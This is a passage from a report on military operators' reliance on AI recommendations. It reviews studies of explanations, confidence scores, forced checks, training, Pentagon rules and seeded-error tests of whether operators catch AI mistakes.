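But when people also saw the age of the information, they accepted 44 per cent of the wrong advice, and d′ fell to about 1.7. Wright and colleagues suggest that the age was ambiguous and that this ambiguity encouraged people to accept the software's advice. For example, a participant who learns that a fog report is four hours old also has to know how long fog lasts to judge whether the report still holds.

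The drone's operator needs to know how the age of the data affects the decision, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier point that they need to know how old the data are. "Vehicles reported two hours ago" leaves them to guess the effect. The threshold of 0.44 is seven-eighths of 0.50, so the display could instead tell the operator to stay in A if there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the vehicles have left. Wright and colleagues did not test a message like this, so we don't know whether it would work better.

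The group that judged best also trusted the software least, significantly less than the group that saw the age. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so some distrust was justified. A developer who chose between these displays by how much users said they trusted the software would have picked the one that showed the age, and its users would have accepted more than twice as much wrong advice.

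In a second experiment, people could see the hazards on the proposed route as well as on the current one. The reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, perhaps because they added little to what people could already see on the map. The results also depended more on the person. According to the 2018 article, people whose questionnaire answers suggested that they were prone to complacency did worse than others when the software gave reasons, but not when it gave none. So a unit can't assume that reasons that help one operator will help everyone on the shift.

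The first experiment also gave people more time than many operators have. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, and then the simulation paused until they decided. Without that pause, an operator may not have time to compare the AI's reason with a message from headquarters.

### Where the benefits may not carry over

Explanations may help less when software carries out a series of steps than when it controls one part of a system. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant operations. In two, people performed better when they could see what the automation was doing to individual components. The benefit did not appear in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. The paper advises caution about extending the transparency principle to agents. This is relevant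 to the Pentagon's Agent Network, whose agents also work through many steps.

More recent work has mostly proposed designs. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and the people who supervise them from shore. It suggests linking each manoeuvre on the screen to the collision-avoidance rule behind it. A military display could similarly link a recommendation to the order that set its priorities, so the operator could check whether the order is still in force. The review also proposes software that estimates how busy the operator is and adjusts how much it explains, but this is a proposed framework rather than an experimental result.

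Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a person and an AI system judging whether a cyberattack on air defences would cause too much harm to civilians. Exchanging explanations at first increased the simulated person's expertise and the AI's competence. But the equations assume that feedback improves both, and no people took part, so the result isn't evidence that explanations help. Maathuis and Cools also cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which people came to understand a robot better without necessarily performing better as a team. Testers therefore shouldn't treat an operator's ability to explain the software as proof that the operator can catch its mistakes.

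### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the recommendation. This is easy to arrange for the drone, because the software uses the numbers in the table to recommend B. Anyone can repeat the calculation, change an input and see the result change as it would in the software.

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If an operator asks it where to send the drone and why, it may write "sector B" and then a paragraph about vehicles there. That paragraph is more generated text that fits the answer, not a record of the computation that produced "sector B". The model might have chosen B because it came first in the list or because the reports about it were longer, and still have written about vehicles.

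Developers can have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning can then influence the answer, because the model generates the answer from all the text so far. But the order of the list is also part of that text, and can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Testers can check whether the reason a model cites affects its recommendation by changing the inputs. Suppose a model recommended B in 100 cases and cited a report of vehicles each time. Testers delete the report and run the cases again. If the model still recommends B in 90 of them, the report was seldom necessary for the answer. They should also rerun the original cases unchanged, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If 8 of those answers change as well, the 10 changes after the deletion are very weak evidence that the report affected the recommendation.

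This test can't prove that an explanation is false. Two pieces of information may each have been enough for the model to recommend B. If the explanation mentioned only one, deleting that one would not change the recommendation. Testers can also reverse the order of the sectors. If this often changes the recommendation but the explanation never mentions the order, the explanation has left out a cause.

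An unfaithful reason can still be useful. If the stated reason for recommending B is that there are vehicles there, the operator can check this against the map, whatever led the model to recommend B. But the operator can't use the stated reason to work out what would reverse the recommendation. In the drone example, the score falls by a known amount if the vehicles leave, whereas a language model that had given the vehicles as its reason might still recommend B and output a new reason.

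An optimiser, software that calculates the best plan, can also be hard to explain when it assigns many drones at once. It might send one drone to area B only because a second can cover area A, which is possible only because a third has enough fuel. No single factor explains the move. The software can instead rerun the calculation with the first drone kept in area A and report how much worse the best remaining plan is, so the operator can compare that alternative with the recommendation without following every step.

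Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a recommendation may not expose errors in its inputs. Explaining why an optimiser recommended a strike would not reveal that a classifier had mislabelled a milk lorry, and the 0.50 for sector B might likewise come from a model whose workings nobody can see.

Some systems may use an optimiser to choose the plan and a language model to describe it. The description can then be wrong even if the plan is right, such as when the model writes that B is "far better" than C but the difference is 0.1. Designers can reduce this risk by inserting the optimiser's figures into a fixed sentence instead of letting the language model write its own.

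### Do explanations make people accept wrong advice?

A well-worded explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing, so explanations might do more harm than good. Suppose an explanation makes an operator 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. If the software is right 80 times in 100, the operator accepts eight more right recommendations and two more wrong ones. As with veto mode, the explanation helps only if accepting wrong advice does less than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

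Explanations had mixed effects on whether people accepted wrong advice in these experiments. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw a reason accepted about two fewer wrong recommendations out of six than people who saw none. Mercado and colleagues' participants also got better at rejecting wrong plans as they saw more information. But the explanations that Schemmer and colleagues tested did not significantly help people resist wrong advice, and when Wright and colleagues added the age of the information, people accepted more wrong advice than with the reason alone.

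Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from how easily participants could check the explanations. Wright's and Mercado's participants had information that the software's advice did not reflect, and the explanation showed them where to use it. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answering law school admission questions with an AI's help usually had only the question and the AI's argument. If they couldn't check the argument, it could only persuade them. This is still a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied only how easily people could check an explanation.

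The software in these experiments was also wrong unusually often, in a third of RoboLeader's recommendations and three-eighths of those in Mercado's study. Participants therefore had good reason to read the explanations, but an operator whose software is rarely wrong may stop reading them.

The wording of an explanation can determine whether an operator who reads it has anything to check. "Sector B has the best overall score given current priorities" could accompany any recommendation. With "Vehicles reported in B at 13:40; stay in A if they have left", the operator can ask over the radio whether the vehicles are still there.

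## Which displays, procedures and training improve the operator's judgement?

An operator who has time to check only some recommendations needs help choosing which ones. Designers can provide that help through displays, and commanders through procedures and training. Most of the evidence on what works comes from civilians. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust between people and machines directly. Most tried to build trust into the technology, for example by making systems more reliable or easier to explain.

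### Confidence shown case by case

A classifier that labels a truck "rocket launcher" can give a confidence score for that label. If the scores are accurate, labels with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time, and the operator can apply the override rule directly to the score. When following wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the operator should override any label with less than 80 per cent confidence.

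Suppose that 60 of 100 labels have a confidence of 95 per cent and the other 40 have less than 60 per cent. The operator accepts the first group and holds fire on the second. The table counts one unit of harm for each right label rejected and four for each wrong label accepted. In the last column, snow has made the model less accurate on the first group without lowering its confidence:

| | Scores accurate | Scores too high |
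|---|---|---|
| **60 high-confidence labels** | 57 right, 3 wrong | 42 right, 18 wrong |
| **40 low-confidence labels** | 23 right, 17 wrong | 23 right, 17 wrong |
| **Harm if the operator follows the scores** | 35 | 95 |
| **Harm if the operator rejects every label** | 80 | 65 |

Accurate scores cut the harm by more than half, but scores that are too high leave operators worse off than if they had ignored the software.

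Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) reports that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing an AI's confidence in each case can improve trust calibration, but saw no improvement in performance. An operator who sees a low score learns that the AI's label for a vehicle is doubtful, but not what the vehicle is. If operators have to supply their own answer, their decisions improve only if they are more accurate than the software on the doubtful cases.

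*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested the effect of wrong confidence scores on a military task. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience flew an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. In each of four missions, a tablet gave a confidence score for each of five tracks, which could be real targets or decoys. Participants had to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open each aircraft's sensor readings to check the combined score.

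Participants identified fewer tracks correctly in missions where the scores were wrong from the start, so the option to check did not fully protect them. Their trust averaged 2.37 out of 5 in those missions and 3.82 in missions that began with accurate scores. Being told after each decision whether they had been right helped them adjust, but a real crew may not find out until hours later, if at all.

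Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few confidence scores in a mission set people's trust, and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly alter it. If so, an operator whose shift starts in clear weather may be slow to react when fog comes in. The result is uncertain because the paper's text and design table are inconsistent about which scores were wrong in two of the four missions. The experiment also had no group without confidence scores, so it can't show whether displaying them is better than giving a recommendation alone.

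### Warnings about untested conditions

A model can give a very confident label to an image unlike any it was trained on. Designers could therefore add a separate warning, such as "not tested in snow", that appears when conditions differ from those in testing. If it appeared on every label all winter, operators would probably stop reading it. If the warning also told them what to do, such as confirm the label with a second sensor, they would at least have a next step.

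General warnings seem to have little effect. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot system that estimates how much users trust it. When that trust seems too high, it displays a fixed message asking them to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The message alone left their estimated trust unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions. However, the estimate depends mostly on whether people accept the chatbot's answers, so it might also stay unchanged when someone checks an answer, finds it sound and accepts it.

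Drivers ignore warnings too. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount that the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In 2023, Tesla made the alerts more prominent and had the software suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Regulators began investigating that update four months later.

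A military system could similarly withhold its recommendations in untested conditions. This would prevent operators from following wrong advice in those conditions, but they would also lose any correct advice the system would have given.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Operators can also form their own view before they see the software's answer. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people who made their own prediction first came closer to following the AI as often as they should have, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

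Specialists who decide before seeing an AI's advice may also not make the best use of it. Reverberi and colleagues (2022) had 21 endoscopists diagnose bowel lesions from videos, then see an AI's diagnosis and decide again. The scores that Henrique and Santos report from that study work out to about 80 per cent accuracy for the doctors' first answers, 85 per cent for their final answers and 87 per cent for the AI alone. The advice helped the doctors, but they would have done slightly better by accepting all of it. All of them decided first, so these figures can't show how deciding first affected the results.

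In the earlier time budget, the software takes 10 seconds to produce a recommendation. An operator who watches the raw video during those seconds can form a first opinion about the truck without using any of the 35-second decision window. If the operator isn't busy with something else, 10 seconds is enough for a simple question, such as whether the truck is a launcher, but not for drafting a complete course of action.

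### Forced checks

Forced checks, or cognitive forcing functions, are steps that the user must complete before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs on 199 people making decisions about food. The AI's suggestion appeared after a delay, only when the person asked for it, or only after the person had given an answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), but users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. That later paper applies such designs to writing with AI, which puts far less pressure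 on people than a decision about a strike.

When over-reliance falls, people may be better at spotting wrong advice, or they may only be more cautious. If a forced check only made operator B, from the earlier example, more cautious by half a standard deviation, they would reject about two more wrong recommendations and six more right ones. The check would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation did at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the check led the operator to new information, such as a second sensor's reading, it could reduce both kinds of mistake.

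Forced checks also take time. Requiring the operator to type a reason, a 10-second step, would raise the work for each recommendation from 35 seconds to 45, more than the decision window allows. A designer could instead enforce the 15-second check already in the plan by keeping the approval button inactive until the operator has opened a second source. This adds no planned time, but a busy operator can no longer skip the check, so some recommendations will expire. Locking the button therefore makes more sense for strikes than for camera movements.

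### A second person who checks independently

Suppose a colleague as skilled as operator B checks the 80 recommendations that B accepted against a different source, and can stop any of them. The colleague will probably catch three of the four wrong ones and mistakenly stop about four of the 76 right ones. If the colleague instead looks at the same yellow box on the same video as B, the same things may mislead them both. The colleague might then catch only one wrong recommendation while still stopping four right ones.

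The second check need not delay the decision if both people start at the same time, but the unit needs another trained person on every shift. The unit must also keep that person's judgement independent, for example by having them record it before they hear the operator's. Second checks without this independence have worked poorly in practice, as with airline pilots who confirm each other's entries and on the *Vincennes*, where several people mistakenly came to believe that the aircraft was descending.

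### Software that responds to the operator's trust

Adaptive methods are designed to intervene only when they detect that an operator is relying on the software too much or too little, whereas a fixed warning appears whether or not the operator needs it.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, inferred people's trust from their behaviour. In an online experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. They could do the inspection themselves or leave it to the drone's software, which became less reliable in some weather. If someone kept using the software when they would have done better without it, a cue prompted them to reconsider. Simple cues significantly improved calibration when people were trusting the software too much. However, the method requires rough estimates of how reliable the software and the operator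 are in current conditions, which are difficult to make if nobody has tested the software in those conditions.

Henrique and Santos propose a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which choice works best in which circumstances. It uses the facts of a case and the person's and the AI's answers to estimate the best answer, then marks each of their answers as one to trust or not. It updates its estimates after receiving the outcome. An operator might see the label "rocket launcher" marked as one not to trust because past labels of that kind had often been wrong in similar conditions.

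They tested the bandit only on stored data from three earlier experiments, which covered speed dating, the risk posed by released defendants and the endoscopists' diagnoses. They report that it earned 10 to 38 per cent more reward. For the endoscopists, the best version would have been right about 96 per cent of the time.

These gains probably overstate what a unit could expect. Henrique and Santos tried three versions of the algorithm, and a different one did best on each dataset. On every dataset, at least one version did worse than the people in the original experiment, and a unit would have to choose a version before knowing the results. The endoscopists' data contain an average of about 17 diagnoses per video, so the algorithm may have partly learned the answers for individual lesions. No one tested whether people would follow the marks. The method also assumes immediate, accurate feedback,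 but a unit may never learn what was under the trees.

CRiDiT estimates the user's trust and the software's trustworthiness separately and treats the gap between them as a sign of miscalibration. Ding and colleagues tested it with live users, but a researcher secretly inserted errors and corrections and rated their importance. Correcting the AI's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of apparent over-trust, largely because each correction automatically raised the software's trustworthiness score. The users' estimated trust rose in three of the six, so the gap could narrow without users becoming more careful.

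The software's starting score was also a problem. It came from a general knowledge test rather than the tasks at hand, and was so high that the system classed the user as too distrustful at the start of every session. The system responds to that state with a message that users can rely on the software. A military system that started from a vendor's benchmark score could encourage too much reliance in the same way.

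Other researchers ask operators about their trust during the task. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a continuous trust score that people can update at any time. Twenty-eight people, 11 of them with military service, directed simulated drones to find and supply tornado survivors. The quality of the software's suggested routes changed every three minutes without notice. When people reported high trust, they behaved more trustingly towards the suggestions.

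Scielzo and Lin put this score on the tablet in their F-16 simulator, where it blinked if nobody had updated it for 45 seconds. If each update takes two seconds, updating it every 45 seconds takes about 4 per cent of the operator's time. The score rose and fell with the accuracy of the recommendations but did not significantly predict how well people identified targets. Measuring heart rate would be less distracting, but heart rate's average change around feedback was only about a fourteenth of its normal variation, and the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the wireless data.

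| Method | Users | Task | Did the software respond to users' trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Okamura and Yamada's cues** | 116 live | Road inspection with a simulated drone | Yes |
| **Contextual bandit** | Stored data only | Dating, defendants, medical diagnosis | No |
| **CRiDiT** | 15 live | Hiring, finance, law | Yes, with a researcher's help |
| **Continuous trust score** | 28 live in each of two experiments | Rescue drones; attack on air defences | No |

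### Practice with failures

Operators can learn where software fails by working through cases in which it does. Hawley recommends long, hands-on training with "tough cases" that stretch trainees' skill and their understanding of the system. Before 2003, Patriot training concentrated on certifying soldiers to join a crew. Instructors judged trainees by whether they carried out set procedures correctly, so a trainee could pass without having to decide that the computer was wrong.

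After the Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003, the Army added similar incidents to the training and taught soldiers to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved on from their posts before becoming truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script. Crews who have rehearsed one past accident may be unprepared for a different one, so trainers should vary the failures that crews practise.

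Trainers should also tell trainees how common failures are in real use. If the software is wrong in half of the practice cases but only a tenth of real ones, trainees may learn to reject advice they should accept. Trainers could first use many failures to teach people what to look for, then run a session with the real error rate. Hawley's recommendations rest on decades of experience with Patriot, not on a comparison of crews trained in different ways.

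War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, by two serving US officers and a researcher, argues that operators should also learn about their own habits. It cites evidence that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to other vehicles, which offset some of the brakes' safety benefit. The article claims that teaching people about this tendency helps them correct it, but offers no test with military AI. The West Point results also give some reason to doubt the claim, since people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice.

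### Patriot and Aegis training

The US Army and Navy have trained crews differently to use similar air-defence automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army encouraged crews to favour the system, while the Navy encouraged them to favour human judgement. The Army made automatic engagement the default, and after the 1991 Gulf War it cut training and used less experienced crews. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

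A 1991 Navy training manual warned that friend-or-foe equipment may be faulty and advised crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But it also told them to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct response. Under that rule, a civilian aircraft or a friendly one with a broken transponder could still be at risk.

The comparison shows that a service can encourage or discourage reliance on the same kind of automation. It does not show which training works better, because the two services faced different threats and the evidence comes from only a few accidents. The *Vincennes* crew, whose service favoured human judgement, disregarded accurate altitude data.

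Hawley draws a broader lesson from "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier decks, which have few accidents despite dangerous work. Their staff stay alert to small errors and correct them early. He thinks Patriot units did not meet this standard before 2003 and still did not in 2017. He warns that people find it hard to remain wary for long periods, so it isn't enough for a commander to order crews to be vigilant.

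### Feedback on acceptances and rejections

Operators can improve if they find out which of their decisions were right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, immediate feedback and a small payment led people to reject wrong advice more often and correct advice slightly less often. A unit could provide similar feedback after each shift by comparing the log of which recommendations operators accepted or rejected with what happened.

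But a unit usually learns more about the recommendations it follows than about those it rejects. After a strike, someone assesses the damage. If the operator holds fire, the truck may drive away and nobody finds out what it was. If the unit learns the truth about 90 per cent of the recommendations that operator B accepted and 25 per cent of those B rejected, the software will appear to have been right in about 90 per cent of the cases with a known outcome, although it was right in 80 per cent of all cases.

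That feedback would teach operators to trust the software too much, because most of the software's mistakes missing from it are ones the operators caught. The unit can reduce the problem by investigating a random sample of rejected recommendations. Reviewing the software's saved data doesn't delay the decision, but an analyst has to do it later.

### Refreshers after software updates

After a software update, an operator's experience with the old version can be misleading. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that Tesla drivers receive new driving software with written notes but no test. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system tended to carry their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. They recommend setting standards for what users must understand and, where appropriate, requalifying users after a change.

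Organisations may resist retraining because it costs money. According to War on the Rocks, Boeing used flight-control software to make the 737 Max handle like an older 737, partly so that pilots would not need the training required for a new aircraft. Faulty sensors later caused that software to push two aircraft into repeated dives, and both crashed. The article recommends introducing military AI gradually, using it in training before certifying it for operations.

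A refresher needs carefully chosen examples. If an updated model is wrong in 10 per cent of forest images, an operator who practises on 20 of these images chosen at random has a 12 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. Trainers could run the old and new versions on the same stored images and show operators the cases where the answers differ. Twenty cases at 35 seconds each would take about 12 minutes, plus time for discussion. The session should include cases where the new version is better, or operators may remember only its new mistakes.

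### How a commander's reaction changes the next decision

Operators may also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. With the same four-to-one ratio of harms as before, they should override when the chance that the software is wrong is above 20 per cent. If the commander criticises every override that turns out to be unnecessary, and the criticism adds three units of personal harm, an unnecessary override counts as four units for the operator instead of one. If operators expect no blame for following the software, wrongly following it still counts as four units, so they will wait until the chance of error is above 50 per cent.

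In the earlier example of a sensor that contradicts a label, overriding was the right decision, although 64 out of 100 such overrides would prove unnecessary. If every unnecessary override were criticised, an operator who made three would have a 95 per cent chance of being criticised at least once. After that, they might accept a label despite the same evidence against it, and a log would record their greater agreement with the software as an improvement.

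Punishing operators only for striking the wrong vehicle makes them override too often. If a wrong strike carries a penalty of 15 units on top of its four units of harm, and an unnecessary override does one unit of harm and carries no penalty, operators will override whenever the chance of error exceeds 5 per cent. They would then reject even an ordinary label with a 10 per cent chance of error, which makes the software almost useless.

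Commanders can avoid both problems by reviewing what the operator knew at the time and whether they made the checks they had time for. By that standard, an operator who held fire because a report contradicted the label did well, even if the truck was a launcher. Approving the strike without opening an available report was a poor decision even if the label was right. Hawley reasoned similarly about the loss of the F/A-18, objecting to the proposed reprimand because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders had reinforced.

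Holding operators responsible for these checks could reduce automation bias if they have the time and information to do them. If they don't, blame can't improve their judgement and may only lead them to reject more advice or avoid recording their doubts.

### Which mistakes each remedy reduces

The remedies differ in whether they help operators tell right advice from wrong or only change how readily they accept it:

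| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate confidence scores** | Could fall | Could fall |
| **Confidence scores that are too high** | Likely to rise | Could fall |
| **General warnings** | Little change in the CRiDiT test | Little change in the CRiDiT test |
| **Forced checks** | Fell in experiments | May rise if people only become more cautious |
| **Second person who can stop an action** | Should fall, if the person is independent | Likely to rise |
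| **Cues when trust is too high** | Should fall | May rise if the cues are mistimed |
| **Feedback with payment** | Fell | Fell slightly |
| **Practice with failures** | Should fall | May rise if practice exaggerates the error rate |
| **Blame for unnecessary overrides** | Likely to rise | Likely to fall |
| **Blame only for following wrong advice** | Likely to fall | Likely to rise |

The entries for general warnings, forced checks and feedback describe experimental results, but none of those experiments used a military task. The other entries are predictions based on how the remedies work. Of these remedies, only feedback with payment reduced both kinds of mistake in an experiment, but the participants were online volunteers solving puzzles, and they learned the right answer immediately.

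## How can a unit show that its operators can catch the AI's mistakes?

Nobody has tested most of these remedies on military crews, so a unit that adopts one has to find out for itself whether its operators catch more mistakes. US rules require realistic testing of weapons with some autonomy, but they are much less clear about software that only makes recommendations.

### What the US rules require

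The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to leave room for human judgement over the use of force and to have screens and controls that trained operators can readily understand. These should show the system's status, make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must also establish training for each system and test the system in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt.

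Testers can check whether operators can predict the system's actions by pausing a simulation and asking them what it will do next. The officer whose order led a Patriot battery to fire on an F/A-18 in 2003 would probably have given the wrong answer.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend a base or a ship against sudden or mass attacks, but they must still be tested.

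The directive may soon change. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

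Congress may also put some of these requirements into law. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), would require that operators have a way to intervene or stop a system and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The House version is less specific. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026).

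### Rules for software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it excludes software that moves a surveillance drone from one sector to another, even if the move leaves a patrol without cover. It is less clear whether the directive applies to software that ranks weapons against a target. Just Security notes that it is also unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action, such as those in the Pentagon's Agent Network. The Pentagon could therefore test a missile thoroughly under the directive without having to test the software that suggested its target.

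A 2021 Pentagon memo covers AI more broadly, with six tenets that include verification and real-time monitoring. But Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, points out that a memo is not a department instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that her office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, though some of the projects were at an early stage.

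International commitments cover recommendations more clearly. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding, but it applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing countries undertake to train users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias, to test systems for clearly defined uses throughout their life cycles, and to keep the ability to switch them off. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use also call for testing within well-defined uses, and Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 internal defence ministry directive, covers AI throughout the country's armed forces.

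A unit has to decide for itself what share of the AI's mistakes its operators must catch, because the US directive, the declaration and NATO's principles do not set a figure. It then has to design a test that can show whether its operators meet that figure.

### A test of operators and software together

The test should use the unit's own operators, the version of the software they will use, and their normal interruptions, such as radio calls and chat messages. It should also present recommendations at more than one rate, because in the earlier time budget an operator could check every recommendation at one a minute but at most half of them at two a minute. If operators catch 95 per cent of mistakes at the slower rate and 50 per cent at the faster one, an average would understate the first result and overstate the second.

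Testers then insert seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations made on purpose. A test that contained only wrong labels would show nothing about whether operators notice old data or a missing request, so the errors should be of several kinds:

| Seeded error | Example | How the operator could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong label** | A milk lorry appears as a rocket launcher | Compare the label with the video or a second sensor |
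| **Old data** | The software treats a two-hour-old sighting as current | Read the time of the report |
| **Missing request** | The software lists a drone as free although a patrol has asked for cover | Check the radio log |
| **Old priorities** | The ranking uses this morning's orders | Check the commander's latest order |
| **Missing warning** | A real launcher has no yellow box | Scan the raw video |
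| **Side effect** | Approving one drone's move also moves another | Read the full list of changes |
| **Change after approval** | A group of tanks scatters after the operator approves a strike on it | Keep watching, and recall the drones |

In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have split up by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval lets the drones hunt for the separate tanks. A test that ended when the operator pressed "approve" would miss this problem.

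Testers should seed only errors that an operator could discover in the time available. This rules out errors such as a school that is still on an old target list. Testers could instead plant such errors in the list and see whether its reviewers find them.

The test also needs recommendations that look wrong but are right. For example, the software might recommend a slower artillery battery over the nearest drone because low cloud would block the drone's view. An operator who rejects anything unusual would catch many seeded errors, but would also reject this recommendation. Someone who catches all 60 seeded errors but also rejects 30 of 60 surprising but correct recommendations still needs more training.

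Units should seed errors in simulators and exercises. In a real operation, a seeded error that nobody noticed could kill someone.

### How many errors to seed

Suppose operators miss a share *m* of seeded errors and each result is independent. The chance that they miss none of *n* errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If *m* is 5 per cent, the chance of no misses in 60 errors is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. A unit with no misses in 60 can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 5 per cent (the upper limit is about 4.9).

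One miss in 60 raises that limit to 7.7 per cent, and three misses raise it to 12.4 per cent. A unit that wants to allow one miss and still show a miss rate below 5 per cent needs 93 errors. It has to choose the number beforehand, because the stated confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding errors after each miss until the result looks good enough.

A unit can test its operators faster by inserting errors into the AI's recommendations than by waiting for the software to make its own. If one recommendation in ten contains an inserted error, operators will see 60 errors in 600 recommendations, which takes 10 hours at one recommendation a minute. The testers already know where those errors are. If the software is wrong once in 100 recommendations, it would take about 6,000 recommendations, or 100 hours, to make 60 mistakes of its own, and someone would have to check all 6,000 to find them.

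The 60 results also have to be independent. If ten operators each see the same six errors, the unit has 60 results but has been tested on only six errors, which may all be easy. If one operator sees all 60, the commander learns little about the rest of the shift. Spreading 60 different errors across 12 operators tells the commander more about the unit but little about each person. An operator who catches all five of their errors could still have a miss rate as high as 45 per cent.

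Testing only a few errors of each kind leaves the miss rate for that kind uncertain. If the 60 errors include ten of each of six kinds and operators catch them all, the true miss rate for any one kind, such as missing requests, could still be as high as 26 per cent. To show a miss rate below 5 per cent for one kind, a unit needs about 60 errors of that kind, all caught.

### Why frequent errors make operators look better

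Operators who often see mistakes become more suspicious, and by the earlier rule for overriding they should. The table applies that rule to an operator with a d′ of 2.5, the measure of how well someone tells right advice from wrong. Following wrong advice is again four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, and the operator always uses the best cut-off for the error rate:

| Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
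|---|---|---|
| **1 in 3** | 6% | 17% |
| **1 in 10** | 18% | 6% |
| **1 in 100** | 51% | 0.6% |

The operator is equally skilled in each row. A unit that tested its operators with one wrong recommendation in three would report that they miss 6 per cent of mistakes, but the same operators could miss half in real use. The result also depends on how harmful a wrong strike is compared with an unnecessary delay. If it were 100 times as harmful, the operator would follow only about 10 per cent of wrong advice, even when the software was wrong once in 100 times.

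Real operators may do worse than the table suggests, because it does not account for the possibility that they look less carefully when mistakes are rare. They may also do better in a test because they know they are being tested.

A unit can run two kinds of test. A short session with many errors measures how well operators tell right advice from wrong. Planting a few errors in ordinary exercises shows how often operators catch them when they aren't expecting any. If operators handle 300 recommendations a shift and the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, three planted errors a shift would raise the error rate to about 2 per cent. The unit would need 20 shifts to collect 60 results. It should also keep replacing the planted errors, because operators will tell the next shift about the ones they found.

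### What to record

Catching an error involves more than noticing it, and an operator can fail at any step. A unit's results for 60 seeded errors might look like this:

| Step | Errors | Share of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator noticed a problem** | 54 | 90% |
| **Operator rejected or changed the recommendation** | 48 | 80% |
| **The override took effect in time** | 45 | 75% |
| **The replacement decision was sound** | 36 | 60% |

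A unit that recorded only whether operators noticed the AI's mistakes would report 90 per cent, although the operators prevented only 60 per cent of the bad outcomes. The 60 per cent figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 47 to 71 per cent.

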